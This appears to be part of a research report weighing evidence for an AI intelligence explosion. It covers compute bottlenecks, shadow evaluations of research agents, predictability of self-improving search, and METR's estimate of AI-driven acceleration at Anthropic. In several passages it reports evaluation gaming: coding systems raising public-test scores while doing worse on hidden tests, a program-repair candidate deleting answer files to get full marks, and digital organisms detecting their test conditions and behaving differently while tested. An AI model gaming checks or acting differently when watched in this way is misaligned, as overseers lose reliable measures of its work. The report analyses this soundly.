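However, Amdahl's law sets a fixed ceiling on the speedup only if the human share of the work stays the same. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) presents a model in which better technology lets the same chips do more research and also shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. If this share started at 10 percent and halved each time the technology level doubled, the ceiling would rise from 10x to 20x to 40x. If the share never shrank, the extra AI researchers would spend more and more of their time waiting for people.

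A similar result holds for the economy as a whole. According to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, bottlenecks make each additional AI worker less valuable, but growth can still become explosive if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough. Even then, if the feedback is only just strong enough, the explosion could take many decades, and people living through it might reasonably call it gradual.

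### Computing power for experiments

Even a company that had automated every human task would need chips to test its ideas. How much this would slow it down depends on whether researchers and chips are substitutes or complements. Two inputs are substitutes if plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other, as with buses and trains. They are complements if each is of little use without the other, as with left and right shoes. Careful thought can replace some experiments, which suggests that researchers and chips are substitutes, but ideas eventually have to be tested by experiment, which suggests that they are complements.

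Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, represent research effort with a standard economic formula:

$$F(K, L) = \left(\gamma K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-\gamma)L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

Here $K$ is the computing power available for research, $L$ is the amount of research labour, human or AI, and $\gamma$ sets their relative weight. The elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, is above 1 when computing power and labour are substitutes and below 1 when they are complements.

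Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.5, $K$ and $L$ both start at 1, and the workforce then grows a thousandfold while the number of chips stays the same. If $\sigma$ is 2, research effort rises about 266-fold. If $\sigma$ is 0.5, it almost doubles, and adding more researchers could never take it past double. If chips and researchers are complements, software could therefore improve explosively only if ideas became easier to find as it improved. Whitfill and Wu think this is fairly implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then also cause an explosion.

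To estimate $\sigma$, they studied OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, when computing power became much cheaper relative to salaries. If companies respond to such a change by greatly increasing their computing power per employee, computing power and employees are probably substitutes. They estimated $\sigma$ at 2.58, well above 1.

Whitfill and Wu then assumed instead that researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest models. The price of such an experiment has risen faster than wages, because the models have grown so much. On this assumption, the estimate fell to −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers contribute nothing without extra experiments. The table shows both estimates and some of the checks.

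| Data or method | $\sigma$, using total computing power | $\sigma$, using near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 yearly observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of computing prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe the results of these checks as qualitatively similar, but in the bottom row the first estimate drops below 1, which would make researchers and chips complements in both versions. The second estimate is more consistent, but it depends on research computing power, for which Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures. They relied on a single report about OpenAI in 2024 and assumed that every company used a third as much computing power for research as for training in every year. This implies that the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run never changed, and they warn that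 the estimate could be badly wrong as a result.

If the second version is right, more efficient algorithms wouldn't relieve the shortage, because they would make the largest model more powerful along with each experiment, and the company could still run only the same number of near-frontier experiments. Learning from smaller runs would help more. If a run a thousandth the size of the largest one is just as informative, a company can run a thousand experiments with the compute that one full-size run would take. AI researchers who could learn as much from runs a tenth of that size would get ten times as many experiments from the same chips. Whitfill and Wu's model assumes that the ability to learn from smaller runs stays constant.

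*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that both sides rely on weaker data than most people realise. Whitfill and Wu's results support this, since the same 27 observations can be read as evidence either that a software explosion is plausible or that a shortage of chips would prevent it.

### Ideas that get harder to find

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and three other economists found that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Cunningham and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that steady progress requires ever more research effort in fields from agriculture to semiconductors. People who expect gradual progress often take this as evidence that automated AI research would soon slow down.

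But the chip figures don't show that self-improvement would stay gradual. Chip density doubled roughly 20 times in four decades, while the number of researchers doubled a little more than four times. That puts the returns to research at nearly 5, far above the 1 needed for automated research to keep a steady pace. Ideas became much harder to find, but if chips had been able to design their own successors, there could still have been an explosion. Like the estimates for AI, the figure is probably too high, because it attributes to researchers alone progress that also required increasingly expensive equipment.

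Everyone in the debate accepts that software improvements get harder to find, but they disagree about how quickly. Smith reports that Garicano and Alex Imas reached a less explosive conclusion than Eth and Davidson. They found that each unit of AI progress has taken more resources than the last, and that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. This makes an explosion less likely, but it doesn't show that the returns are below 1.

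Automation might also let AI research benefit from progress in other fields. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* models a network of research fields in which progress in one makes the others more productive. These spillovers, together with the economic feedback described earlier, can offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

Naam adds that companies may need better AI just to maintain their present pace. For example, if the returns to research are 1 and software doubles every year, research effort must double every year too. AI could provide all of this increase, and progress would look as steady as when companies increased effort by hiring people. Companies could therefore use AI heavily in research without progress accelerating.

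### Limits of tests and of self-made data

A company whose research is fully automated still has to decide which changes count as improvements. Evolutionary search improves whatever its evaluator measures, which is why some of the coding systems described above raised their scores on public tests while doing worse on hidden ones. Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that automating AI research isn't sufficient for superintelligence. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one once people optimize for it. An automated company could keep raising its benchmark scores while making much slower progress on the abilities it wants.

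In *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?*, the economist Robin Hanson notes that many people think AI has improved faster in mathematics and programming because the results are easy to verify. He compares this with a country that trains its people mainly in mathematics, which identifies good learners but wouldn't make the country rich from selling mathematical advice. It's unclear whether AI that becomes superhuman in a few easily checked fields would also learn everything else easily, or would need separate development for each field. Hanson suspects that general tricks for learning explain little of the difference between more and less intelligent people, so he doubts that gains in a few fields will carry over to most jobs.

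However, the loop needs AI to be good only at AI research, which Patel considers almost as checkable as mathematics. Automated researchers might then find ways to teach AI the other abilities.

They would need training data for this. AI systems can produce their own, but a model trained on its own output can get worse, which researchers call model collapse. Suppose that 1 percent of the passages a model writes concern some rare subject, and its successor is trained on 100 of the model's passages. There is a 37 percent chance that none of the 100 mentions the subject. The successor then learns nothing about it, and neither does any later model trained only on the successor's output. Errors can also build up from one model to the next.

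Developers can reduce the problem by keeping the original data in the mix and discarding bad output. Discarding bad output requires a reliable test, such as running a program or checking a proof, and no comparable test can show whether an essay is wise or a business plan will work. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* describes the hope that automated researchers will generate synthetic data and learning environments, and find an algorithm that learns as efficiently as people do. Patel, whom Smith quotes, expects automated engineers to build tens of thousands of times more training environments than companies have today. But each environment still needs a way to score results, so more environments will help most in fields that already have good tests.

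### The shadow evaluations

Open-ended research is hard to score automatically, so in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) relied on human graders who already knew the questions well. They gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked researchers who had written those papers to grade the results. They call this a shadow evaluation. Because the papers weren't public, the agents couldn't look up the answers or remember them from training.

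Both papers were submissions to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was about detecting when data in a table no longer resemble the data a model learned from. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, \$3,000 of model usage, a separate budget for computing power and full internet access. It could also send drafts to AI reviewers.

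The agents did all the engineering. They debugged their equipment, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers, although most of the collaborators whom Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. But the graders scored the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. They criticised the choice of data and experiments, the writing, and conclusions that didn't follow from the evidence. Both graders also noted that the agents' first ideas resembled their own early approaches.

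The agents abandoned these ideas too soon. The agent working on personas had planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after 5. The other tested six approaches on small or artificial datasets, rejected them all within 14 hours, and then wrote a paper arguing that the kind of detector it had looked for wouldn't work. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent.

The agents also made poor use of criticism. Their AI reviewer never accepted a draft in fifteen rounds of revision, and identified many of the faults that the human graders later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but never started again with a new approach. This suggests that AI may be better at judging research than at doing it. If so, developers could use AI reviewers to train AI to do better research. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything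 would have looked just as accurate.

Two papers are far too few to estimate how often agents fail. An agent that succeeded on half of such questions would still fail twice in a row a quarter of the time. The similarity of the failures is better evidence. The same kinds of failure appeared in two earlier trial runs and in a fifth run, in which GPT-5.6 Sol used different software to attempt the question about tables. That agent spent its whole model budget in just over two days, but its paper also made no new contribution.

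The graders knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own solutions. The core team, which includes Kapoor and Narayanan, also acknowledges that some of its members are known for doubting that self-improvement will soon lead to runaway superintelligence. Kirgis and colleagues released the reviews and most of the agents' records so that others could check their judgement. They plan to repeat the experiment with more papers and newer models.

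Jack Clark of Anthropic made a similar distinction a few months earlier in Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026). He argued that AI can already automate the engineering in AI development, and that models may become creative enough to supply the research ideas too if scaling trends continue. The shadow evaluations support his claim about engineering, but showed that the models of mid-2026 couldn't yet supply the ideas. Kirgis and colleagues don't know how much progress at AI companies depends on such ideas. If most of it comes from improving results on well-defined measures, agents that can't write an original paper could still speed it up a great deal.

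## Whether the gains from evolutionary and self-improving systems can be predicted

People who expect an intelligence explosion and people who expect gradual progress disagree first about how predictable progress is. If a search can stay on a plateau for years and then improve suddenly, slow gains today are weak evidence about next year. If its gains are steady, recent trends are a good guide, and an approach to superintelligence should show up in them beforehand. Predictable progress can still be fast. In the model that Chan and colleagues use, software growth can be explosive and still follow a smooth curve.

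### When better scores lead the wrong way

Suppose the evaluator for the six-digit strings still counts the 1s but gives 000000 a score of 10. Every step towards 000000 except the last lowers the score, so selection drives the population to 111111, which scores 6. A chart of the best score would show a long plateau at 6, then a jump to 10 if a mutation ever flipped all six digits at once.

Researchers call such problems deceptive. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) quotes Lehman and Stanley's definition, in which a deceptive objective misleads a search by "actively pointing the wrong way". Their standard example is a simulated robot in a maze, scored by how close it gets to the exit. A robot in a dead end beside the exit scores well, while one that starts along the only route out may at first move away from the exit, so selection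 discards it.

Lehman and Stanley's novelty search rewards a robot for ending up somewhere that earlier robots haven't, regardless of how close it is to the exit. Once robots have explored the dead ends, only the route to the exit leads anywhere new. In their 2011 experiments, novelty search solved a hard maze in 39 of 40 runs, while a search that rewarded closeness to the exit solved it in 3. *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017) used more deceptive mazes, and in the worst of them the search for closeness failed in all 100 runs. But the space of possible programs is unlimited, unlike the places to end up in a maze, and most new programs are useless, so the coding systems described earlier reward a mixture of variety and performance.

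Picbreeder, a website on which visitors bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked, produced a similar result with human evaluators. Stanley bred a picture of a car from one that looked like an alien's face. The eyes became the wheels, but someone who wanted a car would have had no reason to pick the face. Brian Woolley and Stanley later ran an evolutionary algorithm that scored pictures by how closely they resembled finished Picbreeder images, and it failed to reproduce the more complex ones.

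Evidence of deception in self-improving agents is weaker. The Darwin Gödel Machine's best lineage passed through two dips in score, but a score based on 60 tasks can easily be off by 6 percentage points by chance. *Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades and colleagues, 2026) identified nine tools that drove improvement in such a search. In the paper's rerun of the Darwin Gödel Machine's method, the best agent had only five of them, because the other four had appeared in separate branches. The paper's own system lets two parents learn from each other's changes and test logs. Its best agent combined eight of the nine tools and solved 71.0 percent of SWE-bench, compared with 56.7 percent for the rerun, with the same number of agents.

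Weng and colleagues' system improved fastest in the middle and later stages, which could mean that later improvements built on early discoveries. However, they switched both searches from Claude Haiku 4.5 to the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the last third of each run. The comparison between the two methods is still fair, but late gains with either may have come from the new model.

### The bacteria that learned to eat citrate

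Some changes seem useless when they occur and prove useful only much later. The usual example comes from an experiment that Richard Lenski began in 1988 with twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli*. Their flasks contain a little glucose and a lot of citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't eat when oxygen is present. After about 31,000 generations, one population evolved the ability to eat citrate, and within another 2,000 generations it had grown several times larger. *Evolution of a cross-feeding interaction following a key innovation* (Turner, Blount and colleagues, 2023) found that the citrate eaters released substances that other bacteria evolved to use, so a flask that began with one usable food came to have at least five.

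The first step towards eating citrate was a duplication that switched on a gene for importing it, and this step was probably available from the start. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, added an equivalent change to bacteria that Lenski's group had frozen at different times. The change gave the original ancestor an advantage of about 1 percent, close to the smallest difference they could measure. Bacteria with more useful mutations would have crowded out any that took this step. This evidence doesn't quite fit the explanation people often give, that neutral mutations, which neither helped nor harmed at the time, happened to prepare the way.

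The step then became harder. The same change was harmful in 11 of 23 later strains, and in five of these it reduced fitness by more than 20 percent. In the lineage that eventually succeeded, it increased fitness by slightly over 2 percent. By then large improvements had become rare, so strains that used citrate poorly could survive long enough to acquire the mutations that let them use it well.

At least one of the preparatory mutations was also useful immediately. *Fine-tuning citrate synthase flux potentiates and refines metabolic innovation* (Quandt, Gollihar and colleagues, 2015) found that this mutation helped the bacteria feed on acetate, a waste product of their own growth. Once the bacteria could eat citrate well, the mutation became harmful, and later mutations more than reversed its effect.

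*Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* (Li, Majic and Westmann, 2026) reviews an experiment that gives a clearer case of neutral change. Researchers let mutations build up in a gene for a yellow fluorescent protein while selection kept the protein working as before, then selected for green fluorescence. Populations with these hidden mutations adapted faster and ended up better adapted than populations without them. They also evolved by more varied routes, so the hidden mutations made evolution less predictable. *Using genomics to characterize evolutionary potential for conservation of wild populations* describes an experiment on RNA enzymes in which populations with a lot of hidden variation adapted to a new chemical environment six times faster than those with little.

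Li and colleagues also discuss a study that measured the fitness of more than 260,000 versions of one bacterial enzyme. The study found many local peaks, where any single mutation lowers fitness, but many paths still led uphill to the fittest version. Li and colleagues suggest that such peaks may do less to trap evolution than to make it unpredictable which peak a population will reach.

Lenski's experiment also shows that an overall measure can be predictable when a particular innovation isn't. According to *Microbial Experimental Evolution*, the populations were still adapting after 61,500 generations, though a biologist of an earlier generation might have expected them to stop improving after a few thousand. Their improvement slowed in quite a regular way. In 2013, Michael Wiser, Noah Ribeck and Lenski showed that a simple curve fitted to the first 20,000 generations predicted average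 fitness up to generation 50,000. The curve could not have predicted that one population would start eating citrate.

### Solutions that nobody intended

The people who design an evaluator may be unable to predict what will satisfy it. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 first-hand accounts of surprising results from researchers. In one, Karl Sims tried to evolve virtual creatures that could walk by scoring their average speed over ten simulated seconds. He got tall, rigid creatures that fell over, because falling is an easy way to move fast.

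Another account concerns GenProg, a program that evolves repairs for faulty software. Its evaluator compared each candidate repair's output with correct answers stored in text files. One candidate deleted the files. The evaluator treated the missing files as a perfect match and gave every candidate full marks.

In a third case, Charles Ofria wanted to stop digital organisms from evolving faster replication. He tested each mutant in a separate environment and removed it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Replication rates rose anyway, because the test always used the same inputs and selection favoured organisms that stopped copying themselves when they received those inputs. Ofria then randomised the inputs, but organisms evolved that only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their replication. Some of them passed the test by luck and copied themselves faster afterwards.

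These cases show that a score can jump without a similar jump in ability. They don't show how often this happens, since Lehman and colleagues chose the most striking of 90 submissions. The researchers also warn that such results look more predictable in hindsight than they did at the time.

### How much a longer search can gain

A search is much easier to predict when its source of variation stays the same. Suppose a language model keeps writing programs from one prompt, and their scores follow a normal distribution. On average, the best of 100 programs scores about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 10,000 about 3.9, and the best of a million about 4.9, so the second hundredfold increase gains less than the first. Luck matters little, because the best of 10,000 usually falls within half a standard deviation of its expected value.

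This calculation assumes that the distribution has few extreme scores. If the chance of a score above $x$ were instead proportional to $1/x^2$, a hundredfold increase in effort would typically raise the best score tenfold. A small sample may not show which kind of distribution it came from, because the two differ most in scores too rare to appear in the sample.

A self-improving system also changes the distribution it draws programs from. A program four standard deviations above the mean turns up about once in 32,000 draws. If a better improver raises the mean by one standard deviation, a program that good turns up about once in 740. Li and colleagues note that in biology, similarly, small shifts in the average effect of mutations can greatly change the chance of a rare beneficial one.

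Suppose that in each round the system draws 100 variants centred on the best program so far. If their spread stays the same, each round gains about 2.5 standard deviations. But the spread may widen if the system gets better at making changes, or narrow if it runs out of good ones. The table gives the expected total gain, in units of the original standard deviation.

| Spread of the variants | After 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 10 rounds |
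|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinks by 20% a round | 2.5 | 4.5 | 11 |
| Stays the same | 2.5 | 5.0 | 25 |
| Grows by 20% a round | 2.5 | 5.5 | 65 |

A thousand draws from the original distribution would gain only about 3.2 standard deviations. After two rounds, the three cases are almost impossible to tell apart, because they differ by half a standard deviation and luck alone typically moves the total by 0.6. After ten rounds, the largest gain is nearly six times the smallest. The Darwin Gödel Machine's search levelled off when Zhang and colleagues let only the starting agent make changes, roughly as one would expect from a fixed source of variation. Predicting the gains from an improver that improves itself also requires forecasting how the source will change, and a few early rounds provide little evidence about that.

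### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers have had a similar dispute about sudden gains in language models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Jason Wei et al., 2022) defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models' results would not predict it. For example, small versions of GPT-3 almost always failed at three-digit addition, but performance rose sharply at about 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model).

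Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. Suppose an answer has ten digits and counts as correct only if all ten are right. If a model gets each digit right independently with probability $p$, its chance of a correct answer is $p^{10}$.

| Digits correct | Whole answers correct |
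|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 99% | 90.4% |

The left column rises steadily, while the right column stays near zero and then rises sharply. When Schaeffer and his colleagues scored GPT-3's arithmetic by how close each answer came to the correct one, most of the suddenness disappeared. They also found that over 92 percent of the claimed emergent abilities in one large collection of tasks appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gave credit for a near miss.

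This explains many of the jumps, but they are still important. A bank transfer with one wrong digit goes to the wrong account, so the right-hand column is often the one that matters. The reply suggests predicting a jump by finding a measure that improves smoothly and working out what it implies for the strict score.

Later work found that this sometimes succeeds. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company predicted GPT-4's success rate on a set of programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power. It also notes that some abilities remained hard to predict. In 2024, Charlie Snell and colleagues gave small models extra training on a task to see whether an ability was about to appear. In some cases, this predicted the abilities of models trained with up to four times as much computing power. If the largest training runs grow fivefold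 each year, that is about ten months' notice.

Other results suggest that scoring alone does not explain some jumps. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues reported in 2024 that performance on certain tasks stays at chance until a model's general error in predicting text falls below some threshold, even under scoring rules that give partial credit. Many abilities can be predicted by measuring the right thing in advance, but nobody has a method that works for all of them. All of this work concerns models that people made larger in planned steps. A system that changes its own training method would be harder to forecast, because results from earlier models might no longer apply.

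### Smooth indexes and sudden jumps

Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar game-like environments that people can solve without instructions, made one of the sharpest jumps of 2026. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, the best frontier model scored 0.5 percent when the benchmark came out in March. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 percent on 24 July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on 3 September. It scored 99.9 percent the same day with a different scaffold that used OpenAI's own features for managing long contexts.

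The Epoch Capabilities Index moved much more smoothly. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI estimated from data up to December 2025 that the best score was rising by about 15 points a year. Extending that rate from GPT-5's score of 150 in August 2025 gives about 166 for September 2026, close to the 167 that GPT-6 Astra scored.

The two patterns are compatible. Epoch's index assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's capability $C$ and the benchmark's difficulty $D$:

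$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha (C - D)}}$$

The number $\alpha$ sets how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. The score is close to zero while $C$ is well below $D$, rises quickly as $C$ passes $D$, and then levels off near 100 percent. If capability grows steadily, the score on each benchmark can jump without a jump in the index, which draws on benchmarks of many difficulties.

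The ARC-AGI-3 scores fit this description fairly well. If they are treated as success rates, the odds of success roughly tripled each month, both from March to July and from July to September. But nobody could have calculated this rate in March from a single score near zero. If the odds had doubled once a year, going from 0.5 to 62.7 percent would have taken more than eight years.

The index isn't always predictable either. Epoch found that the index grew about 90 percent faster after April 2024, which implies an earlier rate of about 8 points a year. Extending that slower rate from GPT-4's 125.8 in March 2023 gives about 154 for September 2026, 13 points too low. Important changes can also happen while the index rises steadily. If AI systems could run a research project alone only once they could do every part of it, a small rise in the index might remove the last need for human help.

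### Predicting success without predicting the method

Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *Belief in Intelligence* uses chess to show how someone can predict an outcome without predicting the steps that lead to it. A weak player facing a world champion can be confident of losing but can't predict the champion's moves, because someone who could always predict them would play just as well. Chess ratings make the forecast precise. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91 percent of the available points, and one rated 800 points above about 99 percent.

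Likewise, it makes sense to expect next year's AI models to solve more programming tasks, even though nobody can list the techniques they will use. But chess has fixed rules and an agreed definition of winning, and other tasks may not. Sims could have predicted that his creatures' scores would rise, but he would have been wrong to predict that they would walk. A forecast of success is therefore only as useful as the evaluator that defines success, and it doesn't cover what else the system will do along the way.

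### What would show that overall progress had become unpredictable

A jump on one benchmark wouldn't be enough, since single benchmarks already jump while the index rises steadily. Faster progress wouldn't be enough either, because if the index began rising by a steady 30 points a year, forecasters would be wrong once and could then adjust.

Forecasts published in advance with ranges would provide better evidence. Suppose a forecaster gives ten 90 percent ranges for the index, each for a different period. If the ranges are accurate and the errors independent, the chance of four or more misses is only about 1 percent. Misses that continued after the forecaster had adjusted to each new rate would be strong evidence that overall progress had become unpredictable. Misses in both directions would suggest erratic progress, while repeatedly forecasting too low would suggest that growth kept speeding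 up in a way the forecasting method left out.

If scores on many unrelated benchmarks jumped together without a matching increase in computing power, that would also be informative. The benchmarks would have to be hard enough for the new systems, because measurement error alone can make an index erratic once nearly all its tests are solved. To connect the jump to self-improvement, researchers would need to know whether the AI had changed how it produced its next improvements. A company could test this by giving the old and new versions of its improver the same starting model and computing power, and repeating the comparison often enough to rule out luck.

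## Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

People who expect an explosion and people who expect gradual gains also disagree about how much AI speeds up AI research today. If AI already makes the research much faster, the feedback loop is running, but it is unclear how strong it will get. If AI mostly makes researchers feel faster, Naam is probably right that the loop is still far too weak to sustain itself.

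Uplift is how much faster a person or team works with AI than without it, while AI-attributable acceleration is how much faster overall AI progress is because researchers use AI. An engineer who uses AI to prepare an experiment in an hour instead of a day has a large uplift, but if the experiment then waits a week for available chips, the acceleration is small.

The most detailed evidence on acceleration comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026 by METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI was responsible for most of the increase.

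### What METR examined

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, doing the equivalent of two and a half people's full-time work. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about 15 interviews and took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz lists the data the assessors received: benchmark scores for unreleased models, the history of Anthropic's algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, training compute, spending on AI agents, and staff surveys. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the assessors did not try the unreleased models themselves. The assessment therefore relies on Anthropic's records and on what its employees said.

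The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR as saying that benchmark progress in the past year equaled that of the two years before it. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redraws METR's graph and gives the recent trend as 29 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 15.

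This result depends heavily on the unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October. Anthropic had reported an acceleration of 1.7 in the technical documentation for Haiku 5.5, a smaller model. METR said its figure was higher because it included the newer models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

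### From 1.9 to about 1.7

The figure of 1.9 covers faster progress from every cause. METR's best guess is that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration by October 2026. If the old pace is 1, the increase is 0.9, and AI's part of it is 80 percent of that:

$$1 + 0.8 \times (1.9 - 1) = 1.72$$

So AI-attributable acceleration comes to about 1.7, though this depends a little on what "80 percent of the acceleration" means. On the reading above, Anthropic would have progressed at 1.18 times the old pace without AI. Dividing 1.9 by 1.18 gives 1.6, which is arguably closer to the definition because it compares the same company at the same time with and without AI.

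The uncertainty in METR's two inputs matters much more than this choice. The table applies the first formula to other values. The top row is METR's result when it included models from all developers, and the bottom row is the upper end of the confidence interval.

| Measured acceleration | AI's share is 50% | AI's share is 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| 2.8 | 1.9 | 2.4 |

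METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. If that's right, the rest of the research must have sped up by a factor of more than 1.9. Nobody outside Anthropic knows how much of its earlier gains came from larger training runs, but suppose half did and the other half came from better algorithms and data. If the earlier pace counts as 1 and larger runs still contribute 0.5, then the contribution from algorithms and data must have risen from 0.5 to 1.4 to reach a total of 1.9, making progress on them 2.8 times as fast.

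### How firm the 1.9 is

METR's confidence interval is narrower than its actual uncertainty. Brinsa explains that the interval covers only the error in each model's score. It doesn't account for the choice of models, and it relies on an assumption about how the difficulty of the benchmark tasks is distributed. When METR varied that assumption, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. An estimate of 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration. METR's overall judgement also draws on evidence besides the index, and the team said a true figure near 1.3 or 3 wouldn't surprise it. Not everyone on the team agreed with the central estimate.

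The figure of 1.4 is harder to dismiss because it comes from adding data. Bot Mutiny reports that METR considered two explanations: Anthropic's earlier figures may have been understated, or other developers may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does. The first would make 1.9 look too high, while the second gives less reason to lower it.

It's also unclear whether the pace has changed permanently. Suppose an index normally rises 15 points a year, and one unusually strong model adds 14 more at once. The year's total is 29 points, about what a doubled pace would give, but the next year brings only 15 again. Anthropic's public models look a bit like this, with a step up at Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Dprkay thinks there was a substantial jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, and finds that this fits METR's data well. The three unreleased models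 are evidence against a jump alone, since they kept rising at the faster rate. But there are only three, all from a few months, and dprkay suspects that two of the unreleased versions on the graph share their initial training with public models of the same date.

In November 2026 the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist offered a rival explanation for the change in slope in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. The pace of Epoch's public index nearly doubled in 2024, when reasoning models appeared. Developers train these models by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. Almost all of the 2024 change came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models showed no change that year, but their slope roughly doubled in late 2025. Each company therefore sped up once, by about the same factor. Nostalgebraist questions whether the second speedup needs a new cause, since it could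 be the same training method reaching Anthropic a year later.

METR itself thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large role in the acceleration of late 2025. AI assistance can raise the index only after the models it helps build finish training, so if it caused an acceleration that began in October 2025, the help must have come from even earlier models. Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, attributes much of Anthropic's public acceleration to catching up, since a company that is behind can progress unusually fast by adopting what its rivals have already worked out. He also cites Imas and Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

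Rodriguez gives the usual reply in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted. This argument is reasonable for a single wave of hiring, whose effect should fade as ideas get harder to find, but weaker for a new training method. According to nostalgebraist, OpenAI's faster rate of progress has stayed roughly constant since 2024, so one change of method can apparently raise the pace for longer than Anthropic's acceleration has lasted so far.

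The remaining reason to think AI is the main cause is METR's judgement, which draws on evidence that outsiders can't see and deserves some weight. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, a well-known researcher, had predicted a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 for this year. People who changed their minds are less likely to have read ambiguous evidence to suit themselves. But the 80 percent is a subjective guess, and Anthropic's own staff didn't agree on an answer. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

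### What Anthropic withheld

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Their agreement let Anthropic redact anything that wasn't public and let METR disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. METR writes that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to Mowshowitz, this included METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR acknowledges that the public must therefore rely on METR's judgement far more than is ideal, and that much of the redacted evidence has more than one plausible interpretation.

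ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints the reply of Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder in charge of its scaling policy. He accepts that the redactions make the work harder to check, but says the details are commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR is worried about. He says many of METR's conclusions match his own and promises that Anthropic will publish its own analysis in the coming weeks.

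His second reason is serious, because if the redacted pages describe how to double the pace of research, publishing them could speed up everyone's work. But it doesn't explain why Anthropic's own summary should be vaguer than its private view. According to Brinsa, the public version of the company's August 2026 risk report described a large speed-up from AI that still fell short of a factor of 2. METR read a private version, in which the central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true factor might plausibly exceed 2. From figures in the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

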